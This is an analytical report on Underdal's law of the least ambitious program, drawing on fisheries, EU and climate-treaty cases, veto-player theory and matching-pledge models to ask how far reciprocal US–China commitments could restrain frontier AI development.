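# The law of the least ambitious program and reciprocal pledges to restrain frontier AI

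## What the law says and where it came from

The law of the least ambitious program is the proposition that when an international agreement needs the consent of every important state, it goes no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal stated it in 1980, in a study of fishing in the north-east Atlantic, and scholars have since applied it mostly to environmental treaties. It also bears on a case that looks simpler, in which two rivals each promise to hold back only as far as the other does. The question there is whether the more reluctant rival decides how far both go.

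That question became pressing for artificial intelligence in September 2026, with a round of public calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Anyone who wants the United States to slow down has to take China into account, and one way is to make American restraint conditional on Chinese restraint. If Underdal was right, and if his reasoning carries over from herring to the most capable AI models, such a promise would limit both countries to as much restraint as the less willing one would accept.

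### Fishing in the north-east Atlantic

Underdal (1946–2025) worked from the mid-1970s until 1983 at the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, a Norwegian centre for research on resource and environmental politics (Mitchell 2025, *In Memory of Arild Underdal (1946–2025)*). His book from those years, *The Politics of International Fisheries Management*, dealt with waters where no single government could make the rules. Before 1977, most states' fishing limits extended no more than 12 miles from the coast (Holden, *The Procedures Followed and the Problems Met by the European Economic Community*). Fish beyond that line were common property. A fleet that caught an extra tonne of herring kept all of it, while every fleet shared the loss from a smaller stock the next year, so each country had reason to fish harder than all of them together would have wanted. The forum for agreeing on limits to fishing was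 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, then based on a 1959 convention (Bjørndal 2008, *Overview, Roles, and Performance of the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC)*).

North Sea herring is a good example of this. By 1970 the spawning stock had fallen to around 400,000 tonnes, half the minimum scientists later set, and boats were taking about 600,000 tonnes a year. Simmonds (2007), in *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management*, followed the commission's response year by year. Scientists suggested a ceiling of 500,000 tonnes, but the commission at first had no constitutional power to impose one. In 1973 a majority of the members supported a quota proposal, but a majority was not enough to pass it. In 1974 the members agreed on a limit of 494,000 tonnes for the following year. This was roughly what the fleets had landed in earlier years, and far more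 than the 275,000 tonnes they caught in 1974 or the 313,000 they caught in 1975. Norway had objected because it believed such a limit would regulate nothing, but it withdrew its objection so that there could be an agreement. Simmonds concludes that, in practice, delegates would accept a catch limit only if it did not restrict the catch.

By the end of 1975 the spawning stock was less than a tenth of its 1950s level. The Scottish Secretary, William Ross, told Parliament that scientists had advised against any directed herring fishing in 1976, and that the commission's meeting had produced limited quotas for the first six months (Hansard, 1975). The fishery closed in 1977 and stayed closed until 1983.

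This fits Underdal's law without proving it. Simmonds does not discuss the law, and other things went wrong too: the commission lacked legal powers for years, and delegates treated gaps in the science as a reason to wait. Nor was there a lone holdout. In 1973 almost every country except the sponsors voted down the harsher measures. (Reluctance can still be the majority position in these waters. In November 2025 most members of the present-day commission opposed a mackerel limit in line with scientific advice, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025).)

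### The wording and the reasoning behind it

*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, a 2006 article by the political scientists Hovi and Sprinz, gives the fullest short account of the law. As they reproduce Underdal's statement, if states can manage the problem only through an agreement among all the significant parties, and if they consider the proposed regulation "only on its own merits", then collective action is "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

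Underdal derived this from three assumptions. First, an international rule normally requires the agreement of every state it is meant for. Second, states choose their positions by working out what each option would bring them. Third, each state cares only about its own payoff and is indifferent to other countries' gains.

A made-up fishery shows how the conclusion follows. Three states share a herring stock and negotiate a single percentage by which all of them will cut their catch. State A would accept a cut of up to 40 percent, B up to 25 percent and C up to 10 percent, each provided the other two made the same cut. If the talks fail, each fishes as it likes. All three vote for a proposal of 8 percent, but a proposal of 20 percent fails because C refuses it. If L is the largest common cut a state would accept, the agreed cut r has to satisfy r ≤ L for every state, so r ≤ min(40, 25, 10)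 = 10 percent.

The *ambition* of a proposal is how much cooperation or restraint it demands, which here is the size of the cut. C is the *laggard*, the party willing to accept the least restraint on the matter under negotiation. The *laggard's limit* is the most restraint the laggard would accept if the others accepted it too, which here is 10 percent. The *no-agreement outcome* is what happens if talks fail. In this fishery, every state would act alone, and Underdal's reasoning depends on this assumption. If an existing joint rule would continue instead, the advantage can shift to a different party.

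C's limit differs from what C would do by itself. On its own C might cut nothing, since most of the herring it spared would end up in A's and B's nets. A common cut of 10 percent can therefore be an improvement on no agreement, even though it disappoints A. The 10 percent is also only a ceiling. The three could settle on 5 percent, or fail to reach any agreement because they quarrel over something else.

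Hovi and Sprinz chose this meaning of ambition rather than defining it as distance from the status quo. Under the latter, a plan to abolish a fishing rule would be as ambitious as a plan to add one of equal weight. Their choice seems right for this report, but they concede that it can be very hard to apply. It is unclear, for example, whether a strict quota on one species is more ambitious than a loose quota on ten. Fisheries managers can at least measure catches in tonnes, but there is no such obvious unit for frontier AI restraint, meaning any commitment that slows, limits or places conditions on the development or release of the most capable models. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a cap on computing power demands more than compulsory safety testing.

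Even where states are easy to rank, the laggard may differ from one measure to the next. *The New Law of the Sea and Ocean Management*, Underdal's paper for a 1983 conference, applied the law to each measure separately, so that the fate of each regulation depended on the significant party least keen on it. A country that resists larger mesh sizes may champion closed seasons. When several measures are under negotiation, different states can block different ones, which Underdal called a "rotating veto". Talks can then stall even though every government wants something done. So there is no reason to assume that either the United States or China must be the laggard on every form of AI restraint.

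The law assumes that states care only about their own payoffs, which is the assumption that fits two rivals least well. Underdal treated his assumptions as helpful simplifications. A government that sees AI as a race might reject restraint that would make its own country safer, because the same restraint would help its rival more. That would lower the limit on the restraint it would accept, perhaps to zero. The lower of the two governments' limits would still be the ceiling, so this alone would not change how the law works.

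### What "on its own merits" leaves out

The clause about merits is important because it means that nothing else is being offered, so C judges the herring cut only by what the cut does for C. If A offers C a share of its cod in return for a deeper cut, C judges the two together and may agree to 20 percent. The cod is a *side payment*, a benefit such as money, technology or trade access that one party gives another for accepting more restraint.

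Underdal allowed for this, and also accepted that arguments and political pressure sometimes get a reluctant government to agree. But he thought the odds favoured the opponents of new joint action, because usually the supporters have to make the case for it and most of the opponents can veto it.

The allowance is reasonable, but it makes the law harder to test. If C signs a 20 percent cut, a defender of the law can reply that the cod raised C's limit to 20 percent, so the law held. The same reply works for any outcome, because no state signs what it will not accept. To test the law, researchers have to establish the laggard's limit on the measure alone before bargaining starts, then check whether the agreement goes beyond it.

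### Whose refusal counts

Underdal's *Introduction* (1998) to *The Politics of International Environmental Management* narrowed the claim. As Hovi and Sprinz summarise it, only pivotal parties have a veto in practice. A *pivotal party* is a state without which the others cannot make an agreement, or cannot make one that works. If C owns only two boats, A and B can ignore it and agree on anything up to 25 percent, but if C lands half the herring, its fleet may catch whatever the other two spare.

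Hovi and Sprinz note that even a superpower is not always pivotal. Their example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which came into force although the United States had repudiated it. But a treaty that can come into force without a state may still need that state to work. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, points out that narrowing the climate effort to a supposedly more ambitious group could not succeed for long, because most of the growth in emissions came from the countries outside it. In a pledge between two states, both are pivotal, because there is no smaller coalition to fall back on.

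Having only two parties has some advantages. From 1977, coastal states in the region claimed 200-mile fishing zones, and one government or a few could then make many decisions that every significant fishing state had previously needed to accept. Underdal expected this to ease the deadlock, partly because fewer states took part and partly because a few states in a stable relationship may have more room for package deals.

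The herring fishery's later history gives him some support. In 1995 the stock and the catch were in about as bad a condition as in 1970, but by then the European Union and Norway made the decisions. They halved the catch limit partway through 1996 and agreed on a rule for future catches the next year. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. It is unclear how much the smaller number of parties contributed. Simmonds also credits better science, stakeholders who wanted to preserve the stock, and managers with the authority to act. The Union and Norway were neighbours rather than strategic rivals, and Holden describes how they traded fishing rights every year. The new zones also gave coastal states authority over foreign fleets in their waters. AI has no equivalent, since neither Washington nor Beijing can regulate the other's laboratories.

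### Other names for the idea

Diplomats and journalists know the law in looser forms, most commonly as the "lowest common denominator". The University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) uses the phrase to describe the talks on a plastics treaty, where plastic-producing states have opposed consensus to force a deadlock or weaken ambitious policy. Løvold's *The Consensus Syndrome* applies Underdal's law by name to environmental diplomacy, including those talks. Hovi and Sprinz also cite Klaus Naumann, a German general who once chaired NATO's military committee, for the image of a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship. The image fits as long as the states have to act together, but they can go ahead without a reluctant state that is not pivotal.

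The theory of veto players, actors who must agree to any change, is among the ideas more closely related to the law. In this theory, the status quo has the advantage, whether or not it is the least ambitious option.

### Matching pledges

A *matching pledge* is a promise to restrain oneself only as far as a named rival does. If only A and C shared the fishery, each could promise to match the other's cut. A would be willing to cut by 40 percent, but C would not go past 10, so A's promise would require no more than 10 percent. The matching condition limits the cut just as the consent rule does in a treaty negotiation, though neither country has to sign a joint text or vote. The two may not reach even 10 percent, because each may wait for the other to start.

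Underdal took up a more hopeful version of the idea three decades after the fisheries book. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal and colleagues (2012) asked whether a major emitter such as the European Union could get the United States, China, India or Japan to do more by making its own extra effort conditional on theirs. They estimated that an emission cut by any one of these actors lowers the cost of cutting for all the others, which widens the range of possible deals. But the savings looked too small to change unilateral policy much, and domestic politics tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that stood to lose. In a technology race, one side's slowdown might benefit its rival much more than this, or might look to the rival like a chance to pull ahead. We can't tell which from estimates of the cost of cutting emissions.

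## When the law follows from its assumptions and when it fails

In the herring example, three states could agree on no more than the lowest of their limits. Working out where the limits come from shows what this result depends on. Suppose each state has a favourite common cut in the catch: 20 percent for A, 12.5 percent for B and 5 percent for C. Each likes other cuts less the further they are from its favourite, in either direction. No rule exists yet, so if the talks fail the common cut is zero. A prefers a cut of 39 percent to no agreement, because 39 is 19 points from its favourite and zero is 20 points away, but it would reject 41 percent. A's limit is therefore 40 percent, and the same calculation gives 25 percent for B and 10 percent for C.

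Each state now proposes its favourite cut. A and B prefer all three proposals to nothing, but C prefers only its own. If everyone has to agree, only C's 5 percent cut can pass, as Underdal's law predicts. Each state's range of acceptable cuts starts at zero, and C's range is the shortest. It therefore lies inside the other two, so A and B will accept anything that C accepts.

The example contains two claims. The weaker is that the agreement cannot go beyond C's limit of 10 percent, and the stronger is that the parties adopt C's own proposal of 5 percent. Underdal's wording supports only the weaker claim, but people often mean the stronger one when they say that the least ambitious program prevails. Some of the exceptions that Hovi and Sprinz found in 2006 count against only the stronger claim.

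### Majority voting

If two votes out of three are enough, C loses its veto. Any cut up to 25 percent can pass with the votes of A and B, and C has to make it too. Consensus is still the usual practice in environmental treaties, but Hovi and Sprinz give several examples of majority rule. The International Whaling Commission can amend its main regulations by a three-quarters majority, and the parties to the 1985 ozone convention can adopt an amendment by the same majority if they fail to reach consensus. (Some treaties allow an outvoted state to object and so escape the measure.)

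The European Union has used both unanimity and majority voting, so its history offers some evidence of the voting rule's effect. In the late 1980s, talks on requiring catalytic converters in small cars stalled under unanimity because a sizeable group of governments opposed the requirement. After the rule changed to majority voting, the governments agreed on an ambitious standard, although Hovi and Sprinz say that other factors helped. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, makes a broader claim about the same change. The Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, brought qualified majority voting (a large majority of votes weighted roughly by population) into regular use, and within five years the member states had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The Act also committed them to completing that market, so the voting rule was probably not the only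 cause.

A more recent case concerns EU imports of Russian gas. EU sanctions need unanimity, and Hungary and Slovakia did not want to give up Russian supplies. The Union chose to end the imports through legislation that needed only a qualified majority, and both countries signalled that they would sue (Euronews, 2025). Supporters of the measure overcame the laggards' opposition partly by choosing which voting rule applied.

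EU foreign policy statements still need every member's consent, and the law seems to hold for them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service tends to propose unambitious drafts because it fears vetoes. If that is right, a reluctant member can weaken a text without voting against it. Human Rights Watch wants the veto abolished, but it acknowledges that the EU has made many sanctions decisions under the unanimity rule, including against Russia, Belarus and Myanmar.

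Member states often avoid deciding by majority even where they could. In more than 80 percent of the Council's decisions between 2010 and 2024, no government voted against, according to figures the Centre for European Reform cites. The centre takes this as a sign that governments behave as if unanimity still applied. A government that expects to lose a vote may instead make the best deal it can beforehand and then go along with the majority. The voting record alone can't show which is happening.

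None of this helps much with a pledge between two states, because a majority of two requires both. The United States and China could in principle hand a decision on AI to a larger body that could outvote either of them, but it is hard to see why the more reluctant government would agree.

### When a joint rule already exists

Underdal assumed that if talks fail, each state acts alone. But many talks are about changing a rule that will otherwise stay in force. Suppose the three fishing states already have a common cut of *q* percent. A state whose preferred cut is *x* will accept any new cut between *q* and 2*x* − *q*, which is as far from *x* as *q* is, on the other side. The table below keeps the states, the three proposals and the unanimity rule the same and changes only the cut already in force.

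| Cut already in force | A accepts | B accepts | C accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 40 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 10 | 5 percent passes |
| 12.5 percent | 12.5 to 27.5 | No change | 0 to 12.5 | 12.5 percent stays |
| 20 percent | No change | 5 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 20 percent stays |
| 25 percent | 15 to 25 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 25 | 20 percent passes |

The law holds when no rule is in force. If a 12.5 percent cut is already in force, A wants a deeper cut and C wants a smaller one, so each blocks the other. If a 20 percent cut is in force, A already has what it wants and vetoes any change, so the most ambitious state prevails.

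If the existing cut is 25 percent, all three states find it too strict. B and C would like to weaken it a lot, but A would rather keep 25 percent than drop to 12.5 percent, so it vetoes their proposals. That leaves A's proposal of 20 percent, which B and C both prefer to the existing rule. Hovi and Sprinz describe the general case, in which only the most ambitious proposal is better than the status quo for everyone, so it is the likely winner.

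This exception is more serious for the law, because C votes for 20 percent when it would have refused anything over 10 without the rule. C's preferences are the same in every row of the table, and the only change is in the outcome it gets if it votes no.

### The ratchet

Unanimity makes a rule hard to adopt, but it can therefore also make the rule hard to loosen later, because the state that most wants to keep it can veto any change. One example is the economic sanctions that the United Nations Security Council imposed on Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait. A Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so any one of the five could have blocked the sanctions. Hovi and Sprinz point out that lifting them required a new decision, so any one of the five could also keep them in place.

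This depends on the rule continuing by default, because an expiry date gives the laggard another chance to veto it. If the sanctions had expired every year unless the Council renewed them, a permanent member that disliked them could have vetoed the renewal.

A ratchet can work without unanimity. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, it takes a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species completely and the same majority to remove the ban. Just over a third of the votes can therefore keep a ban in place.

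Hovi and Sprinz also give the example of a British attempt to curb the European Court of Justice. The court had made it easier for individuals to enforce their European rights in national courts, and had held governments liable for breaking European law. At the 1996–97 conference on revising the EU's treaties, Britain proposed to limit that liability to grave and manifest breaches. It also wanted the treaty to state that the court could limit the retrospective effect of its judgments, and to give governments more freedom to apply national time limits to claims. The British minister David Davis told Parliament that the government was committed to stopping the "federalist ratchet" (Hansard, 1996). The proposals failed, and Hovi and Sprinz conclude that this was because every government had to consent to a treaty change.

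The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. In November 1996, negotiators told European Voice (1996) that no other government had put forward specific reforms of the court, and a senior diplomat described a widespread view that nobody should weaken it. Hovi and Sprinz, drawing on the political scientist Jonas Tallberg, count France and Germany among the supporters of the proposals, but it is far from clear that Britain could have won even a majority vote. Britain then changed its position. By December 1997 it had a new government, and when an MP asked what it was doing to promote limits on liability and time limits for claims, the minister answered only "None" (Hansard (1997)). The conference also did little for supporters of closer integration. According to *Federal Ideals and Constitutional Realities in the Amsterdam Treaty* (1998), the resulting treaty did not significantly deepen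 cooperation in the areas it already covered.

The ratchet also can't create an ambitious rule. If C would never accept more than 10 percent and every decision needs its consent, the three states won't adopt a 25 percent rule for A to defend. They need some other way to get there, such as a majority vote, a side payment or a period when C's government is keener than usual. The ratchet can then hold the rule in place after C's enthusiasm fades.

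The law also holds only if countries would lose a lot by leaving. If C can withdraw from the treaty and fish as it likes, A's veto over amendments doesn't matter much. Hovi and Sprinz note that a country may lose less by leaving an environmental treaty than by leaving the European Union. No court or police force could keep the United States or China in an AI agreement. If either left a deal between the two, it would mainly lose the other's restraint. That might be enough to keep a worried government in, but not one that expects to win the race.

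### Theories in which the status quo wins

*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) had already explained why the no-agreement outcome matters so much. It compared the European Community with West Germany, where important federal decisions needed the agreement of regional governments. In both systems, the central authority needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of its member governments. When governments first set up such a system, those with nothing to gain can stay out or demand a side payment. Once it is running and leaving is no longer realistic, a failure to agree keeps existing policies in force, so even one government that likes a policy can preserve it.

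Scharpf's main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept farm prices far above world levels and paid for the surplus this produced. The subsidies rose from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany paid more into the Community's budget than it got back, and it had greatly underestimated how much the cost would grow. By the time it found out, any change needed unanimous agreement. But Germany had itself insisted on the high prices to protect its farmers, and had accepted the policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial exports.

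The trap does more harm when circumstances change quickly, because a rule that nobody can amend may stop serving even its original purpose. This is a serious concern for AI. Suppose two governments agreed on a fixed cap on the computing power used to train a model. Either could veto a revision, so the ratchet might keep the cap in force for years. The cap would restrain AI less each year as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

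The theory of veto players is more general and leads to a similar prediction. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) asks which alternatives all the veto players prefer to the status quo. In the herring example, these are the cuts between zero and 10 percent if there is no existing rule. If a 12.5 percent rule is already in force, there are none, so the rule is completely stable. Adding veto players can't enlarge the set of possible changes and may shrink it. Greater disagreement between them also tends to shrink it.

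Tsebelis's remarks on budget deficits show how this differs from Underdal's law. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players preserves whatever deficits a country is used to, which were high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Other political economists had argued that divided governments cause high deficits. In the same way, a group of states that all hold vetoes will tend to keep the existing rule, whether it is weak or strict.

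Tsebelis's 2000 paper also shows that a veto player whose position lies between those of two others does not affect the outcome. Removing B from the table above, for example, would leave every result the same. So when states disagree along a single line and decide by unanimity, a negotiation among twenty of them has the same outcome as one between the two at the ends. This makes evidence from large treaties more relevant to the United States and China than the difference in numbers suggests. The equivalence no longer holds when states can trade one issue against another, or when some of them can be left out.

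The law and the two theories about the status quo predict much the same outcome when states start with no rule and one of them wants none. Their predictions differ when a joint rule already exists and some states want to weaken it. A first agreement on frontier AI restraint would start with each government acting alone, which is the situation Underdal had in mind. The ratchet and the joint-decision trap would become important only once that agreement existed.

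Other cases fit neither prediction. In the 1980s Britain was the laggard in European talks on pollution from large power plants, and the decision had to be unanimous. Hovi and Sprinz report that other governments compensated Britain's former allies until Britain stood alone, and that it then gave in even though it still had a veto.

### The order of voting

Often several proposals would be better than the status quo for everyone. Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting can then determine which one is adopted, even with only two parties and a unanimity rule.

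With only A and C involved and no rule yet in force, A proposes a cut of 9 percent, which is just within C's limit, and C proposes 5 percent. A state's payoff from a cut is the distance between its favourite cut and zero minus the distance between its favourite and that cut, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|
| 9 percent cut | 9 | 1 |
| 5 percent cut | 5 | 5 |
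| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The two states vote on one proposal first. If either vetoes it, they vote on the other, and if that fails too, there is no agreement. Both know the payoffs and consider the second vote when casting their first.

Suppose they vote on 9 percent first. If it failed, they would vote on 5 percent against nothing, and both would accept it. C therefore vetoes 9 percent to get a payoff of 5 rather than 1, and the result is a 5 percent cut.

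If the order is reversed, the more ambitious proposal wins, even though the states, the proposals and the voting rule are the same. If the 5 percent proposal failed, the remaining choice would be 9 percent or nothing, and C would accept 9 percent because a payoff of 1 is better than zero. A can therefore veto 5 percent safely, and the resulting 9 percent cut raises its payoff from 5 to 9.

This refutes the claim that the laggard's own proposal always prevails, but not the claim about the limit, since 5 and 9 percent are both below the 10 percent that C would accept. The order of voting affects how close the agreement comes to the limit.

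The result also requires both states to treat the second vote as final. If C could veto 9 percent and then have its 5 percent proposal reconsidered, A would lose its advantage. A would also lose it if C could convince A that C would never accept more than 5 percent, but Hovi and Sprinz assume that neither side can make such a threat credible. Two governments negotiating directly have no chairman to fix the agenda, so they might well argue about the order of the votes.

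### Weak treaties as an election strategy

*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models how the next election at home, rather than a reluctant foreign government, can also make a treaty weak. In the model, a government agrees with a foreign country to reduce pollution and accepts a penalty if its own country fails to do so. It then faces an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or take the penalty.

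The country has a green party, which puts the cost of complying at 2, and a brown party, which puts it at 6. The median voter, whose vote decides the election, puts it at 4. Each party complies if the penalty is higher than its own estimate of the cost. Both would comply with a penalty of 7 and neither would with a penalty of 1, so in both cases the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one party over the other.

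With a penalty between 2 and 6, only the green party complies. Battaglini and Harstad call this a weak treaty, and either party can use one to its advantage. A green government sets the penalty just below 6. The median voter would rather comply at a cost of 4 than pay nearly 6, and so has a reason to re-elect the green party. A brown government sets the penalty just above 2. The median voter would rather pay that than comply, so the treaty helps the brown party, which will break it.

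If politicians value office enough, either party will sign a weak treaty, even when a strong treaty or no treaty would be better for the two countries. When governments can also negotiate the size of the promise, they promise more than they would without an election, partly because they know their successors may not carry it out in full.

Battaglini and Harstad see this pattern in the Kyoto Protocol. American negotiators were aiming to keep emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore, who was planning to run for president in 2000, took charge and pushed for a cut of 7 percent. After Gore lost, the new administration dropped plans to ratify. A Liberal government in Canada promised a 6 percent cut, a Conservative government then ignored the target, and in 2011 Canada withdrew. (Canada's exit also shows how little the ratchet can do when a state is willing to leave.)

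Battaglini and Harstad describe their statistical evidence as preliminary, and it is mixed. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental agreements, democracies were more likely to sign within the first five years. This fits the model, but democracies might sign more treaties for many other reasons. In a separate analysis of carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries, treaties seemed to reduce emissions more in democracies in the simpler regressions, the opposite of what the model predicts. The result reversed once they controlled for fixed differences between countries.

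Both explanations predict disappointing treaties, but of different kinds. If Underdal's law is the reason, the treaty's terms will be modest, and the laggard will usually be able to comply because it promised only what it was willing to do. A treaty weakened by elections may have bold terms but be poorly enforced, and compliance will depend on which party is in power. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, one country's reluctance does not limit the deal, because the two countries can pay each other to reach an agreement. The American promise at Kyoto seems to fit this model better than Underdal's law.

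A change in the voting rule would also distinguish the two explanations. If a laggard's veto keeps treaties weak, moving from unanimity to majority voting should make them more ambitious. But it would not stop politicians from signing treaties with the next election in mind.

Both mechanisms could be at work in an AI agreement. The United States has competitive national elections and China does not, and in Battaglini and Harstad's model a government with no election to win has no reason to prefer a weak treaty. Under the model, then, American promises might be bolder than Chinese ones but less likely to last. If Beijing expected the next president to abandon a pledge, it would have less reason to accept restraint in return, and the two governments could agree to less.

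## What two states commit to when each promises to match the other

When two governments exchange matching pledges, what each owes depends only on the wording of the pledges and on what the other does. In this invented example, restraint runs from 0 (none) to 10. Acting alone, state A would choose 1 and state B would choose 0. If the other side did the same, A would accept any level up to 7 and B any level up to 3. B is therefore the laggard, and 3 is the laggard's limit.

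Each government promises to match the other up to its own limit. If *a* is A's restraint and *b* is B's, the pledges are *a* = min(7, *b*) and *b* = min(3, *a*), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. B's pledge never requires more than 3, and A's never requires more restraint than B shows, so A doesn't have to go past 3 either. Up to 3, each pledge requires one state to match the other. Both states therefore keep their word if and only if they choose the same level from 0 to 3, including 0 itself.

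Matching can therefore yield at most the laggard's limit, and it may yield less. Two governments could fully honour their pledges and still do nothing. But at the limit, both would do much more than they would alone, with A going from 1 to 3 and B from 0 to 3.

The bottom of the range is odd because A would choose 1 without any pledge. If A reads its pledge as a promise to do no more than B, and B does nothing, A drops to 0. At any common level below 0.5, the two states show less total restraint than they would without pledges. A can avoid this by reading its pledge as a promise to do at least as much as B. A then still does 1, B has to match it, and the range runs from 1 to 3.

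### Why a state accepts more when its rival matches it

A government acting alone restrains itself only as far as it benefits from its own restraint. Finus (2000) explains in *Game Theory and International Environmental Co-operation* that each government cuts pollution until a further cut would cost more than the damage that cut would prevent at home, ignoring the damage prevented abroad. A government that sees some harm to its own country will make some cuts even without an agreement, as A does, while one that sees no such harm will do nothing, like B.

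Matching changes the calculation because each unit of restraint now brings a second from the other side. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small model in which two identical countries each choose what share *μ* of their emissions to cut. The cut costs a country 0.3*μ*², so each further step costs more than the one before. Each country gains 0.18 times the sum of the two shares.

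A country acting alone stops cutting at 30 percent, because going further would lose it more than the 0.18 it gains. If the other country matches every step, the gain doubles to 0.36, and each would prefer that both cut by 60 percent. The same formula implies that each would still accept a matched cut of up to 90 percent, where its payoff falls back to what it gets with no agreement.

So a country that cuts 30 percent by itself might agree to cut three times as much. The ratio is specific to this formula, but it shows why a government's record of acting alone is a poor guide to its limit. B's record in the first example is zero, yet its limit is 3. That can happen if B gains nothing from its own restraint but a good deal from A's.

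### Choosing a level within the range

Heitzig and colleagues also propose a way to pick one of the many combinations of effort that satisfy everyone's pledges. Each country publishes a schedule of the least it will do for any given level of effort by the others. A fixed rule then selects the highest combination consistent with all the schedules. For A and B this would be 3 and 3.

Their climate example has four countries. Country A passes a law offering one gigatonne of cuts for every two gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to a maximum of 10. B, C and D then each pass a law offering 8 gigatonnes if the world total reaches 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. This works only if each law includes the rule that the highest consistent combination of cuts applies.

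In theory the mechanism does well. Pledges are stable if no group of countries would gain by changing its pledges together. If every country welcomes more effort from the others and finds its own effort burdensome, the stable results are those that no group could improve on for all its members by acting separately. In Heitzig and colleagues' simulations of a simple emissions game, software agents did significantly better than they would have without negotiation but did not reach these results, and the researchers suspected the learning algorithm was the reason. The simulations also assumed that everyone complies. The researchers suggest that in many countries citizens could go to court to enforce such a law, though that would be a weak safeguard where courts do not act against the government.

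### Four changes to the pledges

A can try to improve on the basic exchange by changing its offer. The table shows four ways to do this, each starting from the original limits of 7 and 3.

| Change | A's pledge | B's pledge | What satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | min(7, *b*) | min(3, *a*) | Any common level from 0 to 3 |
| Unconditional base of 2 | At least 2, then min(7, *b*) | min(3, *a*) | Any common level from 2 to 3 |
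| Two units for one | min(7, 2*b*) | min(3, *a*) | 0 and 0, or 6 and 3 |
| Side payment to B | min(7, *b*) | min(5, *a*) | Any common level from 0 to 5 |
| All-or-nothing trigger at 5 | 5 if B does 5, otherwise nothing | None, because 5 is above B's limit | No agreed restraint |

With an *unconditional base*, A promises to do 2 whatever happens and to match B above that. B's own pledge obliges it to do at least 2 as well. This rules out outcomes below 2 but leaves the maximum at 3. A takes some risk, because it would choose only 1 if acting alone, and B might break its promise. A base of 1 would require no more of A than it would do alone, and would still rule out outcomes below 1.

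The European Union and Australia made climate pledges of this kind under the Kyoto Protocol, each setting an unconditional target and offering to do more if international efforts increased, according to Süring and Weikard (2024), in *Coalition Stability in International Environmental Matching Agreements*. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges raised public support for ambitious policy in other countries. These experiments measured public opinion about climate, and the leaders of a rival state may weigh a pledge on AI quite differently.

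If A instead offers *two units for one*, the most the pledges can yield is 6 from A and 3 from B. Most of the lower outcomes disappear, because any step by B obliges A to take a bigger one, which B then has to match. Suppose B starts at 0.5. A goes to 1 and B follows, then A goes to 2 and B follows again. A then goes to 4, but B stops at its limit of 3, and A finishes at 6. The process fails only if neither state does anything.

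The limit of 3 still holds for B but no longer for A, assuming A is willing to restrain itself more than B does. A's limit of 7 was for equal restraint, and a government willing to do 7 in return for 7 may not be willing to do 6 in return for 3.

A *side payment* that lifts B's limit to 5 raises the ceiling for both states. But both could still stop at a low level, such as 1, after A has paid. A would do better to pay only once B reaches 5, but then B has to trust A to pay. Finus describes the same difficulty with money for pollution cuts, where whichever side acts first may get nothing in return. Help in kind is somewhat safer, because the recipient of a cleaner power plant can't easily use it for anything else.

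*Side payments*, a simulation study of climate clubs, found that when countries differ greatly, payments could let one or two large emitters start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of world emissions, provided that the global benefits of cutting are at least about three times the costs. The payments ranged from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

With an *all-or-nothing trigger*, A offers 5 if B does 5, and otherwise nothing. B's limit is still 3, so it refuses. A goes back to 1 and B to 0, although both would have preferred 3 each. A trigger set at 3 would have worked much better, because B could have accepted it and it would have ruled out everything between 0 and 3. So A needs to know B's limit fairly well before making this kind of offer. If it doesn't, it can offer two steps, as Heitzig and colleagues' mechanism allows: 5 if B does 5, and 3 if B does only 3.

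Treaties have a similar device, the minimum participation rule, which sets how many countries must join before the treaty binds anyone. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011) survey the models in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*. If all countries are identical and know everything about each other, such a rule can lead every country to join. But in a model by Black, Levi and de Meza, uncertainty about who will join can make it unwise to require every country to do so. With only two rivals, any such rule would have to require both to join.

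Equal terms can cause deadlock even when nobody issues an ultimatum. Wangler and colleagues describe a model by Kempf and Rossignol in which two countries finance a shared good by taxing at the same rate. If their incomes are far enough apart, the poorer country wants a higher rate and the richer a lower one, and one of the two delegates rejects every compromise.

### Simulations of matching among many countries

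Süring and Weikard tested matching in a climate model with twelve regions. Each region in an agreement chooses a basic cut and adds a fixed fraction of the basic cuts that others make. With no agreement, the regions would together cut 10 percent of projected emissions, while a 93 percent cut would be best for the world as a whole. An agreement counts as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

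The results depended heavily on whose cuts the members matched. When members matched only one another, no agreement was stable and the total cut in emissions stayed at 10 percent. When they also matched outsiders, an agreement among all twelve regions was stable and cut emissions by 58 percent. When they matched only outsiders, the one stable agreement was between the United States and China, and the total cut was 24 percent.

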